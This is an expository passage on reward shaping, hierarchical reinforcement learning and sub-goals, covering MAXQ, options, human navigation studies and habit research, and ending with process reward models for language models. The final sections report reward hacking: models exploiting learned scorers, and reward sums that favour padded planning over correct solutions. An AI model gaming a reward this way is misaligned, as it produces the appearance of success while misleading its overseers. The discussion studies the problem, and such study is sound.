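Timing is another difficulty. The potential should stay high until the animal senses the food's nutritional effects, and the animal has to remember which food caused them. When researchers gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often linked the effects to the wrong pellet. An animal's liking for a food can also change, for example when it comes to dislike something it ate before falling ill. The changed potential would still cancel out as long as it didn't keep changing throughout learning, but the animal might avoid the food and never discover that it was harmless.

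Dayan also applies the idea to pictures. The potential would measure how well an animal's visual system suits what the animal expects to see, and a picture would be pleasant if looking at it improved that fit. Dayan admits it is less clear what wanting would mean here.

### An inherited estimate in place of reward

In the flavour simulation, nutrition still counts as a reward, but Dayan then suggests that there may be no external reward at all. Nothing in the environment scores an animal for eating or drinking. Evolution may instead have given animals a function that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body. A drink that increases expected lifetime would produce a positive prediction error, and an injury would produce a negative one. The animal might not represent the estimate itself, since only changes in it enter the learning rule. Liking and nutrition would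 then be two potentials added together, with liking based on the senses and nutrition on signals from inside the body.

This would explain where primary rewards come from, but the theorem reveals a problem with taking it literally. If the external reward is always zero and every other reward is a change in a potential, every complete life has the same total reward. Suppose a newborn's expected lifetime is 20 years, and the estimate falls to zero at death. Without discounting, the changes add up to −20 whether the animal dies the next day or at 40. An animal that learned perfectly would become indifferent between these lives, just as it became indifferent to the sweet food without nutrition.

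Discounting offers one way out, if the reward is still the plain change in the estimate. That change can be split into two parts:

Φ(next) − Φ(now) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in brackets cancels along any path, which leaves a small reward at every step for being in a state with a long expected lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin's drive works this way, with the potential equal to minus the drive, so their agents prefer to stay near the set point only when they discount future rewards. In this version, the inherited estimate is an ordinary primary reward. Unlike a true shaping bonus, which affects only how fast the animal learns, it permanently affects what the animal prefers.

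### What a cancelling bonus can't fix

Singh and colleagues object that a bonus that preserves the best behaviour is of limited use to an agent that can't reach that behaviour. This is clearest in their worm experiment, where a potential-based bonus would also cancel along every path in the agent's faulty model. The agent would choose the same plan and keep returning to the empty corridor. The reward for neglected actions worked because it didn't cancel and so could change the plan.

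The effect of shaping also fades. For a simple learner that keeps a table of values, adding the bonus is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero, and experience gradually overwrites these starting values. In the version of the box experiment where food appeared only halfway through the agent's life, a shaping reward for playing with boxes would have had to keep the agent opening them until food arrived.

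The objection is weaker for an agent whose only problem is that it learns slowly. A short-lived animal may never learn the best behaviour, but a good potential can still get it closer in the time it has. This is enough for Dayan's account of taste, because digestion eventually provides the correct information.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, pleasure instead corrects errors of judgement that experience never removes. The two accounts predict different behaviour in an animal that has often eaten a sweet food with no nutritional value. The animal should stop seeking the food if sweetness is only an early estimate, but keep seeking it if sweetness is a lasting reward, even though it has learned that no nutrition follows.

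### Safe but not always helpful

Bahrpeyma concludes in a review that the theory mostly shows which bonuses are safe and offers much less guidance on which ones help. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, examined both questions on small grids where an agent had to find the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The agent saw only the squares near it and had no memory. The table shows results for the lava task with the larger of two fields of view, from ten training runs for each bonus.

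| Bonus | Runs that never learned | Average final success | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| For approaching only, straight-line distance | 10 | 0% | 8% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 3 | 61% | 53% |
| Potential, shortest safe path | 0 | 93% | 29% |

The approach-only bonus had the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example, and agents did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs across the lava and wall tasks. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earned less than 1. Using the same straight-line distance as a potential removed this incentive, but agents learned no faster than they did without a bonus, since a straight line often points at the lava instead of the gap. The potential based on the shortest safe path, which required a map that the agent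 never saw, did speed up learning with both fields of view.

The deaths come from the rule that every final state must have a potential of zero, which applies to falling into lava as well as reaching the goal. The potential was −1 at the start and rose toward 0 at the goal, so halfway there, stepping into the lava brought an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward brought about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses for death and success have the same discounted total, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate bonus.

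A negative potential also slightly rewards the agent for standing still when γ is below 1, because γΦ − Φ is then positive. On the wall task with the smaller field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while every run without a bonus learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised all the potentials by 1, except at final states, so that standing still was penalised. Two of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. According to Bahrpeyma, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential can improve learning in neural networks without changing the best behaviour.

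A good potential is hard to find because the ideal one is the set of values that the agent is trying to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimates of those values as the potential. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this helped in some environments and hurt in others. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), an AI model that interprets images and text supplies the potential and can improve it during training. When the potential changes during training, the bonuses still cancel if each step uses the potential in force when the agent left one state and the potential in force when it reached the next. Many systems also learn from stored experience, and Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the second potential in an old record breaks the cancellation.

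These methods leave the goal unchanged even when the AI model's judgement is wrong, but a wrong judgement can still slow learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which turns a language model's feedback into a potential, cautions that there is no limit to how much a bad potential can slow it.

Some useful bonuses, such as rewards for curiosity, don't naturally take the form of a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that corrects them during training. The agent estimates the value of the task and the value of the bonus separately. When an action looks worse for the task, the method limits the bonus so that it can't make that action the best choice overall. According to Bahrpeyma, this preserved the benefit of curiosity in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections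 did no better than an agent with no bonus. But the correction depends on the agent's estimates, which can be wrong early in training.

Language models can also write whole reward programs, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards in its experiments carry no such guarantee. A bonus available at every step may encourage an agent to put off finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't reward endless loops, but it may still lead the agent to choose a route through the milestone over a better one that avoids it.

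## How is a goal divided into sub-goals with their own evaluations?

A shaping bonus is added to the same total as the task's own reward, so it may change the goal unless it cancels out. A designer can instead divide the task into parts and total the rewards for each part separately. Suppose a delivery truck has to fetch a parcel from a shop and take it to a house. One part of its control program learns to fetch the parcel and gets a sub-goal reward when the parcel is on board. Another part evaluates the whole delivery without counting the sub-goal reward.

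Evaluating each sub-goal separately helps because a step toward a sub-goal can look like a step away from the final goal. If a truck must stop at a shop on the far side of town before going to a house, it first has to drive away from the house. A program that judged every move by the truck's distance from the house would never send it to the shop.

A sub-goal also has a definite end. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of world states that an agent treats as equivalent and wants to bring about by its own action. Having the parcel on board is a goal in this sense, whatever the weather or time of day, but getting more reward is not, because no particular amount would complete it.

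### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped develop a program called the General Problem Solver, which set its own sub-goals by *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for an action that would remove it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a sub-goal, which the program handled in the same way.

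At the start of the delivery, the largest difference is that the parcel is at the shop instead of the house. Driving the parcel to the house would remove the difference, but it isn't on the truck, so loading it becomes a sub-goal. The truck has to be at the shop to load it, so reaching the shop becomes a further sub-goal. Nothing prevents the truck from driving to the shop, so it goes there, loads the parcel and drives it to the house.

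The program evaluates each sub-goal as met or unmet, depending on whether the difference is gone. It also needs to know in advance which actions remove which differences and what each action requires. Means-ends analysis alone gives it no reason to prefer a shop five minutes away to one an hour away. Reinforcement learning can supply that preference because it learns a value for each part of the task.

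### Options, managers and workers

In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh published the *options* framework. An option is a stretch of behaviour that an agent can choose as if it were a single action, and it has three components.

| Component | Meaning | For fetching the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Start condition | The states in which the agent may choose the option | The truck is empty |
| Policy | The action to take in each state | Drive toward the shop, then load |
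| End condition | The chance of stopping in each state | 1 when the parcel is on board, otherwise 0 |

A higher-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it ends and then chooses another. If the option took k steps, the prediction error covers all of them at once:

δ = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k) + γᵏV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the shop is 10 steps from the truck and the house is another 10 steps from the shop. With the simple method the monkey used to learn about the log, credit moved back one step per trip, so the truck's first step would get no credit until the twentieth trip. A truck that already knows how to fetch and how to deliver makes only two choices, and the first gets credit on the second trip.

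An option doesn't need a goal. For example, "drive north for five minutes" is a valid option. In early work, the programmer often wrote an option's whole policy. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that many later methods give each option its own reward, known in technical papers as a *pseudo-reward*. If the truck gets a reward of 1 for having the parcel on board, it can learn to fetch the parcel without anyone writing the policy.

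In 1993, Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a stricter separation, called *feudal* reinforcement learning. A manager sets a sub-goal and rewards a worker for reaching it, whether or not the overall task succeeds. If a dispatcher sends a driver to the wrong shop to collect a parcel, the driver still gets the full reward for arriving, even though no delivery follows. A driver who ignores the order and finds the parcel elsewhere gets nothing.

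This lets each of them learn from the right results, even though it seems perverse. The driver learns how to reach any address, and the dispatcher's mistakes don't interfere with that learning. The dispatcher, who is judged by deliveries, learns which address to choose. The dispatcher also sees only a simplified picture of the town and can ignore details such as which lane the truck is in. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the feudal learning method suits only a specific kind of problem and doesn't settle on any well-defined best policy.

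### The value of a part and the value of the rest

Dietterich introduced an alternative called MAXQ in 1998, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives the full theory. In MAXQ, the value of choosing a subtask has two parts:

Q(parent, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(parent, s, subtask)

Here s is the current state. V is the reward the agent can expect while it carries out the subtask. C is the *completion value*, the reward it can expect from the end of the subtask until the parent task is complete.

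Dietterich's example is a taxi that collects a passenger on a grid of 25 squares, but the same arithmetic applies to a truck and a parcel. Each action gives a reward of −1, a successful delivery gives a reward of 20, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose the truck is one square from the parcel, and the house is seven squares from the shop. Fetching the parcel takes one move and one loading action, and delivering it takes seven moves and one unloading action.

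V(fetch) = −1 − 1 = −2

C(whole delivery, fetch) = −7 − 1 + 20 = 12

Q(whole delivery, fetch) = −2 + 12 = 10

The value of fetching divides in the same way. Driving to the shop is worth −1, and the loading that completes the fetch is worth another −1. The truck can therefore store a few separate numbers and add them up when it has to choose.

When each subtask's numbers are stored separately, they can leave out whatever doesn't affect that subtask. The whole task has 500 states, because the truck can be on any of 25 squares, the parcel in any of five places (four stops or the truck itself), and the destination at any of four stops. But the destination doesn't matter while the truck is fetching the parcel. Driving to a given stop depends only on which of the 25 squares the truck is on, and the truck can use the same driving skill for fetching and delivering.

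In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than an ordinary learner when its subtasks ignored irrelevant details. Without this simplification, it did about as well as, or worse than, a rival method that also divided the task. The benefit therefore seems to come more from ignoring irrelevant details than from dividing the task.

The MAXQ equation doesn't include the sub-goal reward. The agent receives that reward only when a subtask ends and uses it only to learn that subtask. Dietterich usually set it to 0 for the intended ending and to a large penalty, such as −100, for any other. If fetching could also end with an empty fuel tank, the penalty would teach the truck to avoid that ending, but it wouldn't count toward the value of the whole delivery, which includes only real rewards and penalties. The truck may still perform the whole task badly even if it performs each part perfectly.

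### Which sub-goals are worth having?

Dietterich left the choice of subtasks to the programmer. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, showed that this choice can speed up or slow down learning. Their simulated agents had to find the shortest path through connected rooms. Compared with an agent that had no ready-made routines, one with routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster, and one with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly.

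A doorway is a *bottleneck*, a place that many routes have to pass through. One common measure of this is *betweenness*, the share of shortest routes between other places that go through a given place. Suppose a town has four places on each side of a river and a single bridge. The eight places form 28 pairs, 16 of which have one place on each side. Every route between the places in those 16 pairs crosses the bridge, so its betweenness is 16/28, or 57%. Knowing how to reach the bridge will therefore help with most deliveries.

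Solway and colleagues define the best set of sub-goals as the set that lets an agent solve all the tasks it may face in the fewest attempts on average. They prove that this set also gives the shortest description of all the solutions. In the river town, for example, the agent can store the way to the bridge once and reuse it for many deliveries.

They then tested whether people find such sub-goals for themselves. Forty participants learned the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations to prepare for making deliveries. They never saw a map, only which three locations were next to each one. Before making any deliveries, they chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, they chose the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others.

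A bus stop belongs in a central place anyway, so this result doesn't show that people divide their routes into parts. Smaller experiments without a bus stop are better evidence. Ten people who were asked to name any location on the shortest route tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the route, and their correct answers were faster when that location was the bottleneck.

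Thirty-five people also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. For one problem, two solutions were equally short, but one crossed fewer boundaries between the regions that Solway and colleagues' theory identifies. Seventeen people mostly chose that solution, and seven mostly chose the other.

### The cost of planning

Most theories agree about obvious bottlenecks, so these experiments can't show which theory is right. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose sub-goals to save effort in planning. They score a plan by what it costs:

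value = −(steps travelled) − (time spent planning)

The best sub-goals are those with the highest average value over all the trips a person might make. Someone going from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café, even if that makes the route slightly longer, because both halves of the trip are easy to plan.

Planning to a sub-goal first can reduce the amount of searching. Suppose a planner on an open grid checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. To find a target 10 steps away, it may have to check 221 squares. If it plans to a halfway point first, it makes two searches of at most 61 squares each, or 122 in total. The benefit depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues found that a planner that wanders at random does worse with a sub-goal, because it might have reached the target without passing through the sub-goal.

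To compare the theories, the researchers examined all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places and drew 30 at random for an experiment. Each participant learned one network by making 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones. Participants then said which place they would visit on the way from one location to another, and which they would set as a sub-goal. The analysis included 806 of the 952 people who finished, leaving out those whose routes were too inefficient.

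Planning cost, calculated for a systematic search method, predicted the answers better than Solway and colleagues' theory did, and betweenness predicted them better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut, since it usually identifies the places that save planning effort and is much easier to work out.

The sub-goals people named only loosely matched the routes they had taken. When several routes were equally short, 75.3% of the chosen routes were consistent with the sub-goal named later, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about which places people regard as good sub-goals than about how they plan each trip.

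### How machines find sub-goals

A learning agent can look for bottlenecks too. One early method compares successful trips with failed ones and picks out places that appear mainly in the successful ones. If the truck delivers its parcel only when it crosses the bridge, the bridge becomes a sub-goal. Other methods analyse a map of all the states and the connections between them. Klissarov and colleagues report that most of these methods struggle in large, continuous environments, where such a map is impractical.

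*Skill chaining* works backward from the goal, much like means-ends analysis, but learns from experience. The truck first learns an option that reaches the house from nearby streets. The area from which this option reliably succeeds becomes the sub-goal of a second option, and the truck keeps adding options until one can start at the depot. The truck has to reach the house by some other means before it can start the chain, so skill chaining doesn't solve the problem of finding the goal.

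Other methods need no external goal. In one called *Diversity Is All You Need*, an agent practises several skills while a second network tries to guess from the agent's state which skill it is using. The reward for a skill is

r = ln q(skill | state) − ln p(skill)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill, and p is how often the agent uses it. With four equally common skills, p is 0.25. If the truck is in a part of town where the network is 90% sure of the right skill, the reward is ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If the network can only guess at random, the reward is zero. The truck therefore learns to drive to four clearly different areas, though none of them need be useful for deliveries.

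A language model can supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Klissarov and colleagues cover methods in which the model gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, writes its rewards as code or acts as the policy itself. A robot with a language model can plan using meaningful skills, such as reaching the stairs, instead of searching through motor commands.

Sub-goals don't have to be separate components. In work on sequence models by Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), for example, a single network encodes options implicitly in its parameters. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work and conclude that whether an agent is hierarchical depends on how it learns its behaviour, not on whether its program has separate modules.

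Finding sub-goals can take more experience and computation than solving the original task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when an agent can reuse them. For example, a driver who delivers parcels in a town every day has more reason to study its bridges than one who will make only a single delivery there.

### Moving the parcel

If the brain also evaluates sub-goals separately, a setback in fetching a package should produce an error signal even when it doesn't set back the delivery as a whole. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a video game in which people drove a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trips, the package suddenly jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

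In their model, being d steps from a target has a value of 0.9ᵈ. Suppose that after its next move the truck should be 7 steps from the parcel and 16 steps from completing the delivery. The table applies their formula to five possible jumps.

| Effect of the jump | Steps to parcel | Steps in all | Error for the delivery | Error for the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither distance changes | 7 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
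| Whole trip shorter | 7 | 11 | +0.12 | 0 |
| Whole trip longer | 7 | 22 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Parcel closer, same trip length | 3 | 16 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Parcel farther, same trip length | 12 | 16 | 0 | −0.18 |

An ordinary learner computes an error only for the delivery, so only a learner that computes a separate error for the sub-goal should react to the last two jumps. The researchers therefore compared those two jumps with jumps that changed neither distance.

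In the first experiment, nine people played while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. When the parcel moved farther away, the recordings showed a negative shift similar to the one that follows disappointing feedback. In a second experiment, brain scans of 30 people showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to ordinary disappointments, increased with the predicted size of the sub-goal error. In a third experiment, with 14 people, the parcel moved closer. Activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that often responds to unexpected rewards, but only on the right side.

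The researchers also tested whether people enjoyed picking up the package for its own sake, because an ordinary learner would then react to these jumps too. They asked 22 other people to choose between two packages, one of which might be closer to the truck but make the whole trip longer. The length of the whole trip strongly affected their choices, while the distance to the package had no detectable effect. The pickup apparently wasn't rewarding in itself, although these were not the people whose brains the researchers had recorded.

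The samples were small, and a jumping package also attracts attention. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues argue that attention alone would have produced a different pattern in the scalp recordings, and that activity in the brain areas that usually shift attention didn't follow the sub-goal error. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites an imaging study by Diuk and colleagues that also supports separate errors for goals and sub-goals.

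None of the three experiments measured dopamine. If dopamine carries both errors, the brain must have some way to tell them apart. Otherwise, a setback on the way to the shop would count against the decision to make the delivery, even when the delivery was still on schedule.

### Progress and frustration

People often feel pleased or frustrated long before they reach a goal. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that such feelings depend on the *rate* of progress:

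feeling = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

Suppose a courier expects to approach the shop at 30 kilometres an hour. The courier feels frustrated at 20, even though the shop is getting closer, and feels good at 40. Carver and Scheier also predicted that someone ahead of schedule will tend to ease off and give some attention to other goals.

Under Keramati and Gutkin's drive theory, any movement toward the desired state would be rewarding, apart from the effect of discounting, but in Carver and Scheier's account, movement that is too slow feels bad. Their account could also explain Castelfranchi's observation that turning off a light brings no particular pleasure, since the switch works exactly as fast as expected.

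The prediction error for a sub-goal behaves in much the same way. In the truck game, a player who is 8 steps from the parcel and moves one step closer gets an error of zero. Standing still for a step gives −0.04, and covering two steps in one move gives +0.05. The learned values already account for the expected rate of progress, so a reward that comes only at the end can still produce a signal about progress at every step.

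Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist, uses such errors to explain frustration. In *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, he starts with a simple quantity:

reward loss = expected reward − obtained reward

If the result is negative, the loss counts as zero. A courier who has a 50% chance of a 10-euro tip expects 5 euros on average, so getting nothing is a loss of 5. But this formula applies only when a reward is due. Hyvärinen gives the example of a cleaning robot that is heading for a dusty room and finds the door locked. The robot wasn't due any reward yet, but it now expects less reward in future, which produces a negative prediction error. The same happens to a courier who finds the road to the shop closed.

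On this account, frustration is useful because it prompts the agent to correct its expectations, and an agent that learns from prediction errors can't avoid it entirely. But a negative prediction error may not be enough to produce a feeling. Hyvärinen separates the feeling of pleasure from the dopamine signal, much as Berridge separates liking from wanting. The experiments with the jumping package measured brain activity and choices, so they don't show whether sub-goal prediction errors feel like anything.

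In *Suffering due to self-needs*, Hyvärinen also suggests that mood is a slower evaluation, which reflects how well a person's methods are working over days or weeks. The courier can take a detour around one closed road, but weeks of late parcels suggest that the courier needs a better way of choosing routes. If every change fails, the best strategy may be to save energy and wait for conditions to improve. According to one theory he discusses, this could explain why people with depression become passive and lose interest in what they were doing.

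## How can an agent meet every sub-goal and still miss the overall goal?

Dividing a task lets an agent learn each part separately, but the best way to finish one part may leave the agent badly placed for the next. Suppose a robot has to leave a room to reach a charger. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the charger, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the charger. A robot that learns "leave the room" as a separate subtask, with a penalty of 1 per step, takes the near door because it is closer. The trip then takes 13 steps instead of 9, even if the robot follows the shortest route from that door to the charger.

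### Best parts and the best whole

Dietterich calls this behaviour *recursively optimal*. Each subtask is done in the best way for its own reward, given how any smaller subtasks within it are done. *Hierarchically optimal* behaviour earns the highest total reward that the division into subtasks allows, which here requires using the far door. The MAXQ equation can represent the value of the 9-step trip, but the subtask of leaving the room gets no information about what follows. The problem can't arise in a room with a single door, and Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers missed it because each of their subtasks could end in only one way.

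A designer can repair the choice by giving a sub-goal reward at each door equal to minus the number of steps that remain.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps after it | Score for leaving only | Score with the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | −3 | −13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | −5 | −9 |

This requires the designer to know the remaining distances in advance. In 1995, Dean and Lin described a way for the agent to find them. If both doors start with a sub-goal reward of 0, the robot first learns to take the near one. It then works out the route from each door to the charger, which gives −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one. These values replace the zeros, and in the next round the robot learns to take the far door. Dean and Lin proved that repeated rounds lead to hierarchically optimal behaviour. But the agent has to solve the divided task again in every round, which isn't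 always faster than solving the undivided task once.

The repair also makes the subtask harder to reuse. If the charger moves, the far door may become the wrong choice, so the robot has to consider the destination while leaving the room. In a room of 25 squares, a routine for reaching the nearest door needs 25 values, one per square. With four possible destinations, a routine that always picks the right door needs 100. Dietterich prefers the simpler routine because it works for every destination, though better for some than for others.

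One compromise is to define a separate subtask for each door and let the higher level choose between them. Two doors then need 50 values however many destinations there are, but each additional door adds 25. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer can also include the destination only in the subtasks where it matters.

An agent can do much worse than take a detour if a subtask's ending is badly defined. In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to go from the left room to a goal in the right room. Suppose the subtask for the right room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish is to go back through a door. It then has to leave the left room again, so it goes back and forth forever, completing every subtask as fast as possible without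 ever reaching the goal.

Dividing a task into sub-goals can rule out the best behaviour for the whole task, so even hierarchically optimal behaviour, the best that the division allows, may fall short of it. In a navigation experiment with landmarks as sub-goals, Dietterich's agent reached its destination about one step sooner, on average, when it could reconsider its sub-goal after every step instead of having to finish it first. An ordinary learner, which had no sub-goals, eventually saved about one more step.

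### Keeping the task's own rewards

A sub-goal can also lead an agent to ignore the reward it loses on the way there. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent started in one room and got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1 for every step. When an agent learned only to reach the hallway quickly, it went straight through the field. The best route went around the field and took long enough to reduce the discounted reward to about 0.84.

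A *reward-respecting subtask* keeps all the rewards and costs of the original task. When it ends, the agent also receives a stopping value:

stopping value = estimated value of the state for the whole task + bonus

The estimated values of the two doors are −10 and −4, so without a bonus the robot would take the far one. But a subtask without a bonus would nearly duplicate the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new. Sutton and colleagues therefore add a bonus for a particular feature, such as being in the hallway, whose value to the main task varies. The agent learns a routine for the times when that value is high. In the door example, a bonus of more than 4 for the near door would make the robot take the 13-step trip again, so a higher-level planner still has to decide when to use the routine.

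The planner had accurate information about what each routine would do. It found the best plan much faster with the reward-respecting route to the hallway than with single steps alone. Adding the shortest route instead made it slower than having no routine at all, perhaps because that route was rarely part of a good plan and considering it took extra computation. All the planners eventually found the best behaviour, so the poor sub-goal here slowed planning but did not change the final result. The better sub-goal may again be harder to reuse, since a routine built on one task's rewards may not suit another.

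### Sub-goals that outlast their purpose

The value of a sub-goal can also disappear after an agent has learned to pursue it. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then put the rats off the pellets by injecting a drug that made the rats ill after they ate some. When the rats were next given the lever, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have connected the lever with pellets they no longer wanted.

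The following year, Adams found that this depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the pellets lost their appeal, but the loss had no detectable effect on rats that had earned food with 500 presses. Psychologists call the persistent behaviour a *habit*, meaning a response that a situation triggers regardless of how much the animal currently values the result.

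Stored values can explain this persistence. After many trips, the monkey has learned to give the log a value of 0.9. If a fig from somewhere else then makes it ill, the log's value stays at 0.9 until the monkey crosses it again and finds the figs there unpleasant too. An animal that imagined the whole trip, including the taste of the fig, could change its mind at the stream. On this explanation, the rats' early presses depend on thinking about the result, and later presses depend on a stored value. That value would still fade with new experience, so the rats' persistence doesn't show that the lever had become a permanent goal.

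Researchers have struggled to induce habits in people experimentally. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. Another test for habit reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. A person acting from habit should keep responding anyway. This test failed to detect habit induction in people, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

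Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an experiment may appear to show a habit only because it didn't reduce the reward's value enough. Someone who still wants the reward a little has a reason to keep responding, and researchers may mistake this for a habit. These experiments provide little support for the idea that a few hundred repetitions are enough to create a habit, though people do have habits outside the laboratory.

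In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the stronger claim that something a person first pursues as a means can become a motive in its own right. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it now that he is a rich banker. This differs from a habit because the sailor wants the sea, while an overtrained rat may press the lever without wanting the food.

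Functional autonomy conflicts with Hull's theory and the prediction-error rule, which both imply that an acquired reward fades once it stops leading to other rewards. But in Allport's example, the sea may have offered excitement and company from the start, and these could have kept it attractive after the wages stopped. The example therefore doesn't show whether the sea went from being a means to being an end in itself or was always partly one.

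Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, used the term *subgoal stomp* for cases where a sub-goal replaces the goal it was meant to serve. The agent's goals may shift, as when someone who wanted money for a better life ends up caring only about money, or a designer may mistake a sub-goal for the final goal from the start. MAXQ guards against the designer's mistake by leaving sub-goal rewards out of the value of the whole task. Many systems that train language models instead add sub-goal rewards to the reward for the whole task.

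### Scoring each step of reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before the answer. During training, it can receive a reward for a correct answer, a score for each step, or both. A second model, called a *process reward model*, normally supplies the step scores. Interest in these models has grown as tasks have become longer. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single reward at the end provides less information, and noisier information, about each step of a long task.

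The survey cites a study by Lightman and colleagues in which scorers trained on individual steps significantly outperformed scorers trained only on final answers. Training the better scorer took 800,000 human judgements of steps. But using a scorer to choose among finished answers is easier than using it to train a model, because training can shift the model toward answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

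*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, gives three reasons for avoiding step scores in training. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

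DeepSeek instead trained a model called R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked its final answers and their format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a strong model can learn to reason without step scores, but step scores might still help, as *DeepSeek-R1* also notes. DeepSeek later used learned reward models for general questions, which have no answer that a rule can check, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in that stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

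How a training program combines step scores also matters. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares adding the scores with using only the lowest. If a scorer gives high marks to sensible planning, moderate marks to correct calculations and a negative mark to an error, the total can still be positive, while the lowest score is negative.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
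| Plans, then makes an error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Solves the problem | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Plans and never solves it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

If an answer's reward is the sum of its step scores, the wrong answer beats the right one because it contains more planning. Each step also gets credit for its own score plus all later ones, so the wrong answer's three planning steps get 2.1, 1.2 and 0.3, while its attempted solution gets −0.6. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, every step up to and including the error gets −0.6, and any steps after it would get nothing.

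Using the lowest score removes the benefit of padding, since ten planning steps score no better than one. But an answer that only plans still gets the highest score (last row of the table), because it contains no risky step.

Cheng and colleagues trained several models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they used sums, training collapsed at step 25. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average results on five mathematics tests. Except for the sum, the trained model's results come from the best version saved during training.

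| Reward during training | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. The advantage of combining the two is less certain than it looks in the table. Nearly all of it came from one test, and on the other four the last three methods all averaged between 45 and 46. But the combination also did best with two other starting models, so it probably helps somewhat.

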